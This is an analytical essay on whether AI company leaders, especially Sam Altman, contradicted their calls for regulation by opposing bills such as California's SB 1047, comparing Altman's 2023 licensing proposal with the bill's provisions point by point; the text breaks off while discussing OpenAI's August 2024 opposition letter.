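# AI company leaders' calls for regulation and their opposition to specific bills

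## The charge and the background needed to judge it

In May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for licensing of the most powerful AI models. Developers would need a public agency's permission to build one, and the agency could revoke that permission. Fifteen months later, California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a bill that put safety duties on the developers of such models. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to the legislator who wrote it.

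Episodes like this led to a broader charge that frontier companies support regulation in general but resist specific bills. Bensinger pointed to this puzzle in the headline of *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, a Reuters piece from the week of the vote. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, had already reported "frantic pushback" that included companies and individuals who had earlier called for regulation.

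A frontier company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Besides OpenAI, the most relevant here are Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta, which has released many of its models for anyone to download and modify; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok.

### How a company takes a position on a bill

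An AI company leader can make a general call for regulation just by speaking in public, but taking a position on a specific bill leaves written records, which are most of the evidence on the charge.

In California, anyone who wants to influence a bill writes to the committee that will hear it. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) sets a deadline of noon on the Monday before the hearing. Staff assume an organisation's position is unchanged until it sends a new letter. Few people get to argue at the hearing. When an Assembly committee took up a later bill, SB 53, in September 2025, the chair allowed two witnesses a side and two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Everyone else could give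 only a name, an organisation and a position. Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to legislators and their staff. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047.

An organisation's registered position is the stance it files with the legislature. Positions come in grades, which organisations define for themselves, with small differences. Two written sets of definitions show the usual meanings. Glasspiegel (2016) drafted one for the California Board of Psychology in *Review and Consideration of Proposed Policy for Legislative Positions*, and ARCA (2025), an association of California centres that serve people with developmental disabilities, adopted the other. Neither set is about AI, but AI companies use the same terms in the letters they file.

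| Registered position | What the organisation means by it | How the Senate privacy committee lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | It wants the bill to become law as written | Support |
| Support if amended | It values the bill but wants changes, and will support it if it gets them | Not listed |
| Neutral | It takes no side, or has dropped its opposition after amendments | Not listed |
| Neutral if amended | It would take no side once lawmakers changed some of the wording | Not listed |
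| Oppose unless amended | It rejects the bill as it stands and has changes in mind that would end its opposition | Opposition |
| Oppose | It objects to something fundamental and wants the bill to fail | Opposition |

The right-hand column can mislead anyone counting supporters and opponents, because conditional opponents are listed as opponents while conditional supporters are left out. Another Senate committee, whose rules appear in the California State Senate's *Position Letters* (2020), also treats a "letter of concern" as no position. On SB 1047, Anthropic filed "support if amended", Google "oppose unless amended" and Meta "concerns". Under those rules, only Google would be listed, as an opponent. Assembly staff record positions in more detail. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of that bill, has a separate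 heading for "oppose unless amended".

An "oppose unless amended" position does not commit a company to supporting the bill once it is amended. ARCA, for example, moves only to neutral on such a bill if it gets every change it wants. A company that does the same has kept its word, even if the bill's author had hoped for an endorsement. Some companies file no position at all. Microsoft told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that it had not taken a position on SB 1047.

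Much of the formal opposition comes from trade associations, which speak for many members. The California Chamber of Commerce, in its *Floor Alert* (2024), told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair SB 1047. Readers cannot tell from such a letter which members wanted it. ARCA forbids its members to take formal positions that differ from its own. If a technology association has a similar rule or habit, a member may stay silent because it agrees or because it is expected not to dissent publicly.

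Once both houses have passed a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it, and another round of letters begins, though some are sent earlier. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for a veto six days before the Assembly voted, while affirming an "important and appropriate role for government regulation of AI". By custom, the subject line of a letter to the governor includes the word "support" or "oppose", or a request to sign or veto. Anthropic's letter to Newsom that week had none of these. The company wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, along with Musk, whom it identified as the head of Tesla. The letters are better evidence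 of who backed a bill than lists in the press.

### Four state bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered companies that spent more than $100 million training a model, or $10 million fine-tuning one (training an existing model further). These companies would have had to write safety plans and show them to the attorney general on request, and they would have faced penalties if a catastrophe followed. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it in September. KQED later reported that he faulted its limited focus on the largest models.

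SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, became law in September 2025. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. The bill contained similar duties but set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended New York act and SB 53 as versions of the same regulatory template.

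Illinois used the same template for SB 315. The law differs in requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that he complained at the signing that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, the audits start a year later, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

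Only Illinois kept its audit requirement. SB 53 once included audits starting in 2030, but its author removed them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's bill also included audits but lost them during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

As of June 2026, Congress had passed nothing comparable, according to the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published by ABC News. President Trump had urged Congress to preempt, or displace, state AI laws that did not fit his policy.

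### The charge as an argument

Critics usually make the charge by putting two quotations side by side. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The company's leader asked for binding rules of a certain kind.
2. A bill contained rules of that kind, or milder ones.
3. The company opposed the bill or weakened it.
4. The company's stated reasons do not explain this.

So the leader's general call is a poor guide to what the company will accept.

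A legislator can use that conclusion to predict whether a company will back the next bill, without taking any view of the company's honesty. But the conclusion requires more than one case, because opposition to a single bill does not establish a pattern.

Premise 1 fails more often than critics acknowledge. A leader who has said only that AI needs oversight hasn't asked for anything specific enough to conflict with a bill. Altman's testimony is the standard example because licensing is a specific rule that can be compared with a bill's text.

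The comparison in premise 2 is difficult because a bill can be milder than a proposal in some ways and stricter in others. In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime." On licensing, then, the bill required less than Altman had proposed. But a bill that requires no license can still be strict on liability, which a company may care about more. The comparison also depends on the draft. The June text created a Frontier Model Division within the state government, and the August amendments removed it, so a complaint about the division that was fair in June might no longer have applied by September.

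For premise 3, opposition is a matter of record, but whether companies weakened bills is less clear. Committee staff listed a dozen ways in which Wiener had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", including dropping the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but they tied none of the changes to a particular company. The opponents on file were trade associations, and the only frontier company on file, Anthropic, supported the bill. A legislator may also weaken his own bill for other reasons. Wiener told KQED that he had amended SB 1047 largely to improve its chances with lawmakers and the governor, at a time when the state faced a large budget deficit. A company that asks for changes of that sort may make a bill both weaker and more likely to pass, and it seems wrong to count this as resistance without looking at what the company did next.

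Most of the dispute is over premise 4. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research group, gave the usual defence to Goldman: "There are sensible proposals for AI regulations," and SB 1047 was not one of them. This is logically sound, since a person can favour building codes and vote against a bad one. But the same defence could be made against any bill, so it has to be judged by whether the company named a change that would fix the fault, and whether its position moved when lawmakers made that change. If a company objects that states are the wrong place for such rules, as OpenAI did in 2024, the test is whether it backs binding rules in the place it prefers. The companies' main defences (bad drafting, conflicting state laws and the case for federal rules) are all attempts to rebut this premise, and each could succeed for one bill and fail for another.

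### Inconsistency, change of mind, insincerity, hypocrisy

If the four premises hold for a company, critics tend to make whichever accusation comes to mind first. There are at least four possible accusations, and each needs different evidence. An invented case helps to distinguish them. The director of a ferry company tells parliament that no ferry should sail without an inspector's certificate. Two years later, the company opposes a bill that would require exactly that.

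Perhaps the safety office wrote the speech, and the legal office, which believes that no official should ever be able to keep a boat in port, wrote the letter against the bill. In that case nobody lied, but the company is inconsistent because it holds two positions that cannot both be right. Showing this requires only the two texts, their dates, and a check that both concern the same thing. A company can, for example, want national inspectors and object to county ones without contradicting itself.

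Or perhaps a neighbouring country tried certificates in the meantime, its ferries sat idle for months, and accidents did not fall, so the director now thinks the idea was a mistake. Changing his mind for this reason can be honourable, but there should be evidence of it, such as an event that could have caused it and a public admission. If the director still calls for certificates while the company lobbies against them, he has not changed his mind.

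In a third version he never wanted certificates. He expected parliament to do nothing and made the speech so that passengers would think well of him. This is insincerity, but the speech can't reveal it because it was cheap talk, meaning he had nothing to lose if it was false. Evidence of insincerity or sincerity has to come from elsewhere. Private memos, or lobbying against certificates in the same month as the speech, could show that he was insincere. If he had spent heavily to get the bill passed, knowing that it would ground half his fleet, that would be a costly signal of sincerity, an act too expensive for someone who did not want the result.

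A hypocritical director does believe that boats need inspecting, but he denounces a rival for sailing without a certificate and then asks parliament to exempt his own fleet. The test is whether he seeks such an exemption and how he behaves when no law compels him. A director who already invites inspectors aboard may be wrong about the bill, but he holds himself to the standard he sets for others.

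Actual accusations mix these up. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI researchers, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the company's complaints about SB 1047 "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that the opposition was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". The letter's charge of insincerity concerns the 2024 objections, not the earlier call for regulation. The remark about betrayal suggests, if anything, that OpenAI had meant what it said earlier about the need for outside checks, since there had to be a plan to betray. Someone who believes both remarks should conclude that the call for regulation was honest and the reasons for opposing the bill were not, which is nearly the opposite of how people usually understand the charge.

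OpenAI's later conduct is just as hard to classify. In 2024 the company wanted federal rules for frontier models "rather than a patchwork of state laws". By July 2026 its chief global affairs officer was praising the California, New York and Illinois laws and recommending their core elements, including independent audits, to other states (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). OpenAI may have changed its mind, plausibly because Congress had not acted for two years. Or, no longer able to stop three state laws, it may have wanted to keep a fourth from being stricter; Lehane warned in the same post against "policy creep". OpenAI's conduct while the Illinois bill was pending is better evidence than its praise for laws already passed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a fierce technology lobby against that bill, which neither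 OpenAI nor Anthropic joined.

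## What company leaders asked for

The first premise of the charge is that a company's leader asked for binding rules of a certain kind. This needs to be tested separately for each leader, because leaders who call for regulation can want quite different things.

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, both asked for regulation. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Senator Dick Durbin telling them that he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a license and whether a new agency should oversee them. Altman said yes to both. Montgomery opposed a new agency but thought that some tools might need a license. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. If Congress had written a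 licensing bill that summer, IBM could have opposed it without contradicting her testimony, but OpenAI would have had to explain why it opposed a policy Altman had supported.

### How specific a call can be

A company leader who calls for regulation can answer up to six questions about it. Each answer rules out some objections the leader could otherwise raise against a bill.

1. **Should there be binding rules at all?** A leader who says yes can't later argue that voluntary promises are enough.
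2. **What kind of rule?** It might be a license, a test that a model must pass, an outside audit, a duty to publish safety plans, or liability for harm. A leader who asks for licensing can't object to a bill just because it makes companies get permission.
3. **Which companies or models?** A leader who wants the rules to fall on the largest developers can't complain that a bill singles them out.
4. **Who enforces the rules?** A leader who asks for a new agency can't fault a bill for creating one.
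5. **Which level of government?** A leader who asks Congress to act has not ruled out state laws, unless he adds that only Congress should act.
6. **Which bill?** A leader who endorses a bill by name can oppose it later only if lawmakers change it or if he admits to changing his mind.

Leaders don't answer these questions in order. Some ask for a regulator without saying what it should require, and others describe a rule in detail without saying who would enforce it. The scale is therefore rough, but it separates calls that can conflict with a bill from those that hardly can.

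### Altman's proposal in 2023

Altman gave his most specific answer to John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, who asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman named three:

- He would create a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can take the license away, and makes sure that developers comply with safety standards.
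- He would write those standards around dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model has to pass before anyone deploys it. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
- He would require audits by independent experts, so that nobody had to rely only on the company or the agency.

Earlier, when Senator Graham asked about licensing, Altman had replied "We've been calling for this" and agreed that an agency should be able to put a developer out of business by revoking its license. Later Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, compared an AI license to the one a company needs before it builds a nuclear reactor, and Altman called this "a great analogy".

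When Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a field, Altman replied that he meant licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he thought might take a long time, and not for what models could do at the time. He told Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, that the easiest way to decide which models need a license was by the computing power that went into them. He preferred to go by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents.

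Altman wanted lighter treatment for smaller developers. He told Ossoff that he did not want to stop start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community, who release models for others to use and modify. He told Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other leading companies. But he did not want to exempt small developers from everything, because a smaller model could still cause great harm. It is not clear whether a small company that built a very capable model would have needed a license, as a rule based on capability would require, or might have been exempt because of its size.

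Altman's written testimony was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation "essential" but wrote only that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Registration is much weaker than licensing, since it may only require a company to tell the government that a model exists. In the section on policy, he did not ask for a new agency, and he suggested that experts and organisations from different fields should develop the safety standards together and keep them up to date. He also did not propose a separate exemption for small developers, though the capability threshold would have spared most of them.

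Critics who quote the exchange with Kennedy are therefore quoting Altman's request in its strongest form. I don't think this weakens their criticism of OpenAI much, because the witnesses were under oath, Kennedy let them name any reforms they liked, and Altman chose licensing.

Altman left open two questions that later became important, liability and the role of the states. When Durbin asked about liability, Altman said that he did not yet know the right answer. When Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed letting people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they couldn't already, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. He was speaking to Congress and also wanted global standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but he did not say whether states should act in the meantime. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, warned that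 companies would struggle if Missouri and California had different rules. Altman then said that he wanted to "echo support" for Marcus, but he went on to talk about international standards, so the remark is weak evidence of an early objection to state laws.

Altman said the license would not have applied to any model that OpenAI was selling in 2023. OpenAI gave up little by asking for it, so the request is weak evidence of what he really wanted. But the first premise of the charge concerns only what he asked for, and the transcript clearly shows that he asked for a license.

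### Other companies' calls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He asked for a testing and auditing regime that would require powerful new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and government national security experts. He cared less than Altman did about whether a new agency ran it. If a government body decides whether a model has passed, this is close to licensing, because the company needs that body's approval to release the model.

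Anthropic asked for less in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024. It proposed requiring developers of frontier models to publish their policies for handling dangerous capabilities and their risk evaluations, with some way to check whether these statements were true. Developers would mostly write their own safety policies, and nobody would have to approve a model before release. Within fifteen months, Anthropic had moved from calling for tests that a model must pass to calling for disclosure rules. This change deserves the same attention from critics as OpenAI's retreat from licensing.

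In its 2024 proposal, Anthropic also urged governments to act within eighteen months. It preferred a federal law but accepted that states might have to go first if Congress was too slow. That position makes it hard for the company to respond to a state bill by asking everyone to wait for Congress. Anthropic also said it had felt positive overall about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a month earlier.

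Musk has called for regulation for longer than the other leaders. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before something went wrong, and he wanted an agency that would first study the field and then write rules. In September 2023, after a private meeting of technology executives and senators, he said that the industry needed a referee. Both times he talked about who should enforce the rules and said very little about what the rules should be. Calls this general would conflict with hardly any bill, although Musk did later endorse a specific one, SB 1047.

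He went further in March 2023 by signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The signatories asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If developers did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for new regulatory authorities, auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI.

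Musk had therefore endorsed more on liability than Altman had, but a signature on a joint letter is weaker evidence of someone's views than his own testimony. Marcus also signed the letter, and when Hawley asked whether he supported the moratorium, he said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". Altman rejected a pause (his answer appears under Hawley's name in the transcript by mistake). A fixed period made no sense to him because nobody had said what should happen when it ended. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training.

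Google's best-known call for regulation, a January 2020 article in the *Financial Times* by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is also the vaguest. Pichai wrote that AI was too important not to regulate. He favoured a proportionate approach that built on existing rules, but did not propose a license, a test or an agency.

Microsoft's position in 2023 was close to Altman's. In May its president, Brad Smith, proposed a new agency and licenses for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

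| Call | Kind of rule | Who is covered | Who enforces | Level of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's answers to senators, 2023 | License, tests before release, audits | Models above a capability threshold | New agency | Federal, with global standards |
| Altman, written testimony, 2023 | License or registration, testing | Models above a capability threshold | Not named | Federal, with international cooperation |
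| Amodei, 2023 | Tests before release, audits | Powerful new models | Left open | Federal |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Published safety policies and risk evaluations | Developers of frontier models | Left open | Federal preferred, states acceptable |
| Musk, 2017 and 2023 | Not specified | Not specified | A regulator | Not specified |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Moratorium, audits, certification, liability | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | New authorities | Not specified |
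| Pichai, 2020 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Smith, 2023 | License | Highly capable models and their data centres | New agency | Federal |

None of these calls endorsed a pending bill, but Altman, Amodei and Smith each described a rule specific enough to compare with one. Anthropic's later proposal did too, though it would require less. Whether Musk asked for a specific rule depends on how much weight one gives his signature. Judging by Pichai's article, Google did not ask for one.

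### Altman's testimony in 2025

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift in posture" since 2023 and reported that Altman called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release.

The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be if the United States followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He was objecting specifically to needing the government's permission to release a model. A developer can test its own model, or pay an outside auditor to do so, without such a requirement.

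Just before this, Cruz had compared SB 1047 to a department of motor vehicles for registering AI models. Altman did not mention the bill in his reply, and SB 1047 did not require a license, so his reply is weak evidence of what he thought of it.

Altman had also changed his mind about who should set standards first. In 2023 he wanted government tests that a model would have to pass. In 2025 he said he was "nervous about standards being set too early" and preferred that the industry work them out before a government body adopted them. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards, Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes.

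He still wanted some rules. When Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked him whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, but added that policy could easily go too far and that he had become more afraid of this "as I have learned more about how the world works." He told Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, that different rules in every state would be "quite bad" and that one "light touch" federal framework would be fine.

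The change can be read in three ways. The most charitable is that Altman had only refined his view. Cruz's question was loaded, and someone could reject a "heavy handed" process for AI in general while still wanting licenses for a handful of the most dangerous models. But Altman did not draw this distinction in his answer to Cruz, or in his answer to Schatz, who gave him an easy opportunity to do so. The timing also counts against this reading. Altman had suggested several capabilities as thresholds for licensing, including helping to create novel biological agents. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its safety report on a research tool that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Someone who supported licensing at that threshold should have supported it more strongly as models approached the threshold.

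Altman's comparison with aeroplanes doesn't support his case either. He told Schatz that passengers want to trust a plane without doing the safety testing themselves. They can do so partly because the government has to certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, which is prior approval.

Another possibility is that Altman was responding to a new administration. President Trump had returned to office in January, promising to remove barriers to AI development, and Cruz complained in his opening statement that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported burdensome rules. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential". Even Schatz said he did not think anybody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style preapproval, so no one was likely to press Altman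 to defend his old idea. At the same hearing, Smith, who had proposed licenses in 2023, agreed with Altman and warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels". Politics might explain why both companies dropped the proposal, but their positions are not independent, because Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and a major investor in it.

Some of Altman's doubts were older, so politics can't be the whole explanation. In 2023 he warned Welch that a new agency might slow American companies and let China get ahead. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, he again favoured an agency to test the most powerful systems, but said regulatory overreach made him nervous.

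The third reading is that Altman reversed himself, and on prior approval I think he did. In 2023 he wanted a government agency to decide who could build the most powerful models, and in 2025 he called government prior approval disastrous. His remark to Schatz comes close to admitting the change. He gave little reason for it. The closest he came was when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe, and Altman said that OpenAI often had to launch new products later there because of a long process before release. Such delay hurts users, but it is also the most predictable effect of licensing, and he must have expected some of it when he proposed the idea. He may have learned something, and the new politics may have made it easier to say so. The public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

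The reversal matters to the charge mainly because of when it happened. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, nine months before Altman's 2025 testimony, so it can't use that testimony to explain its opposition. Critics also can't use the 2023 testimony to show what OpenAI wanted after May 2025.

### What a call commits its speaker to

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the 2023 hearing, warned at its close that many industries tell Congress "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then turn out to dislike every rule. He added that he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness in the witnesses.

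The critics' best argument for treating a general call for regulation as binding is that leaders benefit from making one. Altman's testimony won him senators' trust, praise for his values, and an invitation to help write the rules. If a company accepts these benefits and then fights the bills that follow, legislators have reason to feel cheated. Critics conclude that a leader who calls for regulation takes on a duty to support reasonable bills.

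Defenders reply, as Andrew Ng did over SB 1047, that wanting regulation does not commit anyone to supporting every rule. They are right, but each bill a company opposes makes its leader's general call for regulation less believable, unless the company can say what it would accept.

The supposed duty to support "reasonable" bills is also weak because the two sides disagree about which bills are reasonable. A company that sincerely thinks a bill is bad will not believe that it has broken any duty. It is better to hold leaders to the features they named themselves, by testing whether a company's objection to a bill also applies to its leader's own proposal. IBM could consistently object that a bill regulates the developers of AI models instead of harmful uses, because Montgomery asked for rules on uses, but OpenAI could not, because Altman asked for licenses for developers. An objection that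 it is too early for binding rules, or that rules will slow innovation, would usually count against the leader's proposal as well, in which case the company has to drop the objection or withdraw the call for regulation.

The same test protects companies from unfair accusations. Altman did not ask for new liability or state laws in 2023, so OpenAI could have opposed a bill on either ground without contradicting him. Critics who say he should have accepted both because he "called for regulation" overstate what he asked for.

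The test is hardest on the leaders who were most specific. Altman told senators what he wanted, and critics have compared bills with his answer ever since. Pichai wrote that AI was too important not to regulate, and Google can oppose nearly any bill without contradicting him. This is not to Google's credit, because such a general call gives legislators almost no help in writing a bill.

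## OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 compared with Altman's licensing proposal

SB 1047 is the bill critics most often contrast with Altman's request for licensing. Comparing the two tests the second and third premises of the charge, which are that the bill required no more than Altman had proposed and that OpenAI opposed or weakened it.

This section uses the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to Newsom after the Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI objected to a Board of Frontier Models, which is also in the final text, so the company was reacting to something close to this version.

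### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. By most outside estimates, GPT-4 took about a fifth of that computing power, so the bill, like Altman's license, was aimed at the next generation of models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation. The bill therefore did not cover a start-up that trained a cheap model, however capable the model was.

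Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
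- other harms of comparable gravity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full one on request.

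Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it made that judgement itself and did not need government approval before release. Its first compliance statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, was due within 30 days after release.

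The bill would also have imposed duties on the developer while the model was in use. From January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident, such as a model being stolen or acting in ways no user had requested, that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

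SB 1047 would have let employees and contractors report a violation to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and barred the company from stopping or punishing them. They could also have reported any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it fell below the thresholds and the company had broken no law. This would have gone further than existing law, which, as The Markup (2024) explained, mainly protects employees who report violations of state law. In 2024 a company could build a dangerous model without violating any state law.

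Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have enforced the safety duties by suing. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just above the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The state could also have sought damages, punitive damages and a court order. A developer that wrote a poor safety protocol but caused no such harm or threat would have risked a court order but not this penalty. The bill gave people harmed by a model no new right to sue.

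### Altman's proposal and the bill, point by point

Altman made most of his proposals in answers to senators, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. His written testimony also proposed that companies publish test results. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, later quoted that passage in a letter to him about OpenAI's safety practices, noting that he had called it "vital" that companies test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results.

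| Element | Altman in 2023 | SB 1047 in its final form | The bill compared with the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | License to develop or release a powerful model | None needed | Lacked it |
| Power to stop a developer | Agency revokes the license | Attorney general asks a court for an order | Milder |
| Regulator | New agency that licenses developers and enforces standards | Nine-member board that approves regulations, with enforcement by the attorney general | Milder |
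| Tests before release | Model must pass set tests | Company designs the tests and judges the results | Milder |
| Independent audits | Experts check the model against safety thresholds | Auditor checks the company's compliance every year | Had it, in a different form |
| Publication | Results of evaluations | Redacted protocol and audit report | Milder |
| Who is covered | Models above a threshold of capability or computing power | Models above thresholds of computing power and cost | Had it |
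| Level of government | Federal, with global standards | State | Lacked it |
| Lawsuits and penalties | Not requested | Suits by the attorney general, with penalties tied to training cost | Harsher |
| Incident reports | Not requested | Within 72 hours | Harsher |
| Shutdown capability | Not requested | Required before training | Harsher |
| Whistleblower protection | Not requested | Required | Harsher |
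| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | Not requested | Operators must identify customers who could train a covered model | Harsher |

Audits are the hardest element to compare. Altman wanted experts who could say whether a model met stated standards, down to its percentage score on a given question. SB 1047's auditor would have examined the company, including its internal controls, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak protocol might have received a fairly clean report. However, the audits would have been annual and partly public.

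The two proposals differ more on tests than the table suggests. Senator Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability in itself or only its harmful use, and Altman said both. SB 1047 did not ban any capability. A company could release a model able to provide a great deal of information about pathogens if the company had taken reasonable care and the remaining risk was not unreasonable.

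The entry for lawsuits also needs a qualification, because Altman did not resist them. He told Senator Graham that there should be "clear responsibility by the companies" and that OpenAI was not claiming the legal immunity that protects online platforms from suits over their users' posts. He agreed when Graham said that people can sue the maker of a faulty ladder and that ladders also have to meet standards. Senator Hawley's proposal for private lawsuits went much further than SB 1047, which left enforcement of the safety duties to one elected official.

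SB 1047 required less than Altman's licensing proposal before a release and more after something went wrong, so neither was clearly stricter. Which was stricter overall depends on how much each point matters, and companies will reasonably disagree about that.

Suppose a company finishes a safe model in March. If a licensing agency takes six months to approve it, the company loses six months of sales. Under SB 1047 it could have released the model in March, though it would have had to do some paperwork and undergo an audit. Now suppose the company skipped its own tests and the model helped someone attack a power grid. Under SB 1047 the state could have sued for damages and a share of the training cost. Under Altman's proposal the company would have lost its license, but he never said whether it would also have had to pay. A company would find licensing stricter if it feared delay more than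 a rare disaster, and the bill stricter otherwise. Wiener's office called the bill "light touch" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, which describes its release rules better than its penalties.

The second premise therefore holds for only part of the bill. Where Altman had asked for something, SB 1047 generally contained a milder version or nothing at all, so OpenAI could not consistently object that those parts went too far. The premise fails for the penalties, incident reports, shutdown capability, whistleblower protection and checks on computing customers, and OpenAI could have opposed the bill over these without contradicting Altman.

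### OpenAI's letter of August 2024

OpenAI did not oppose the bill on any of those grounds. Its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, is marked "OPPOSE" in the subject line, without "unless amended". Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for talking with the company over several months, but he wrote a week before the Assembly vote and requested no changes. The letter was also meant for the public, as OpenAI emailed a copy to PYMNTS, according to the outlet's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

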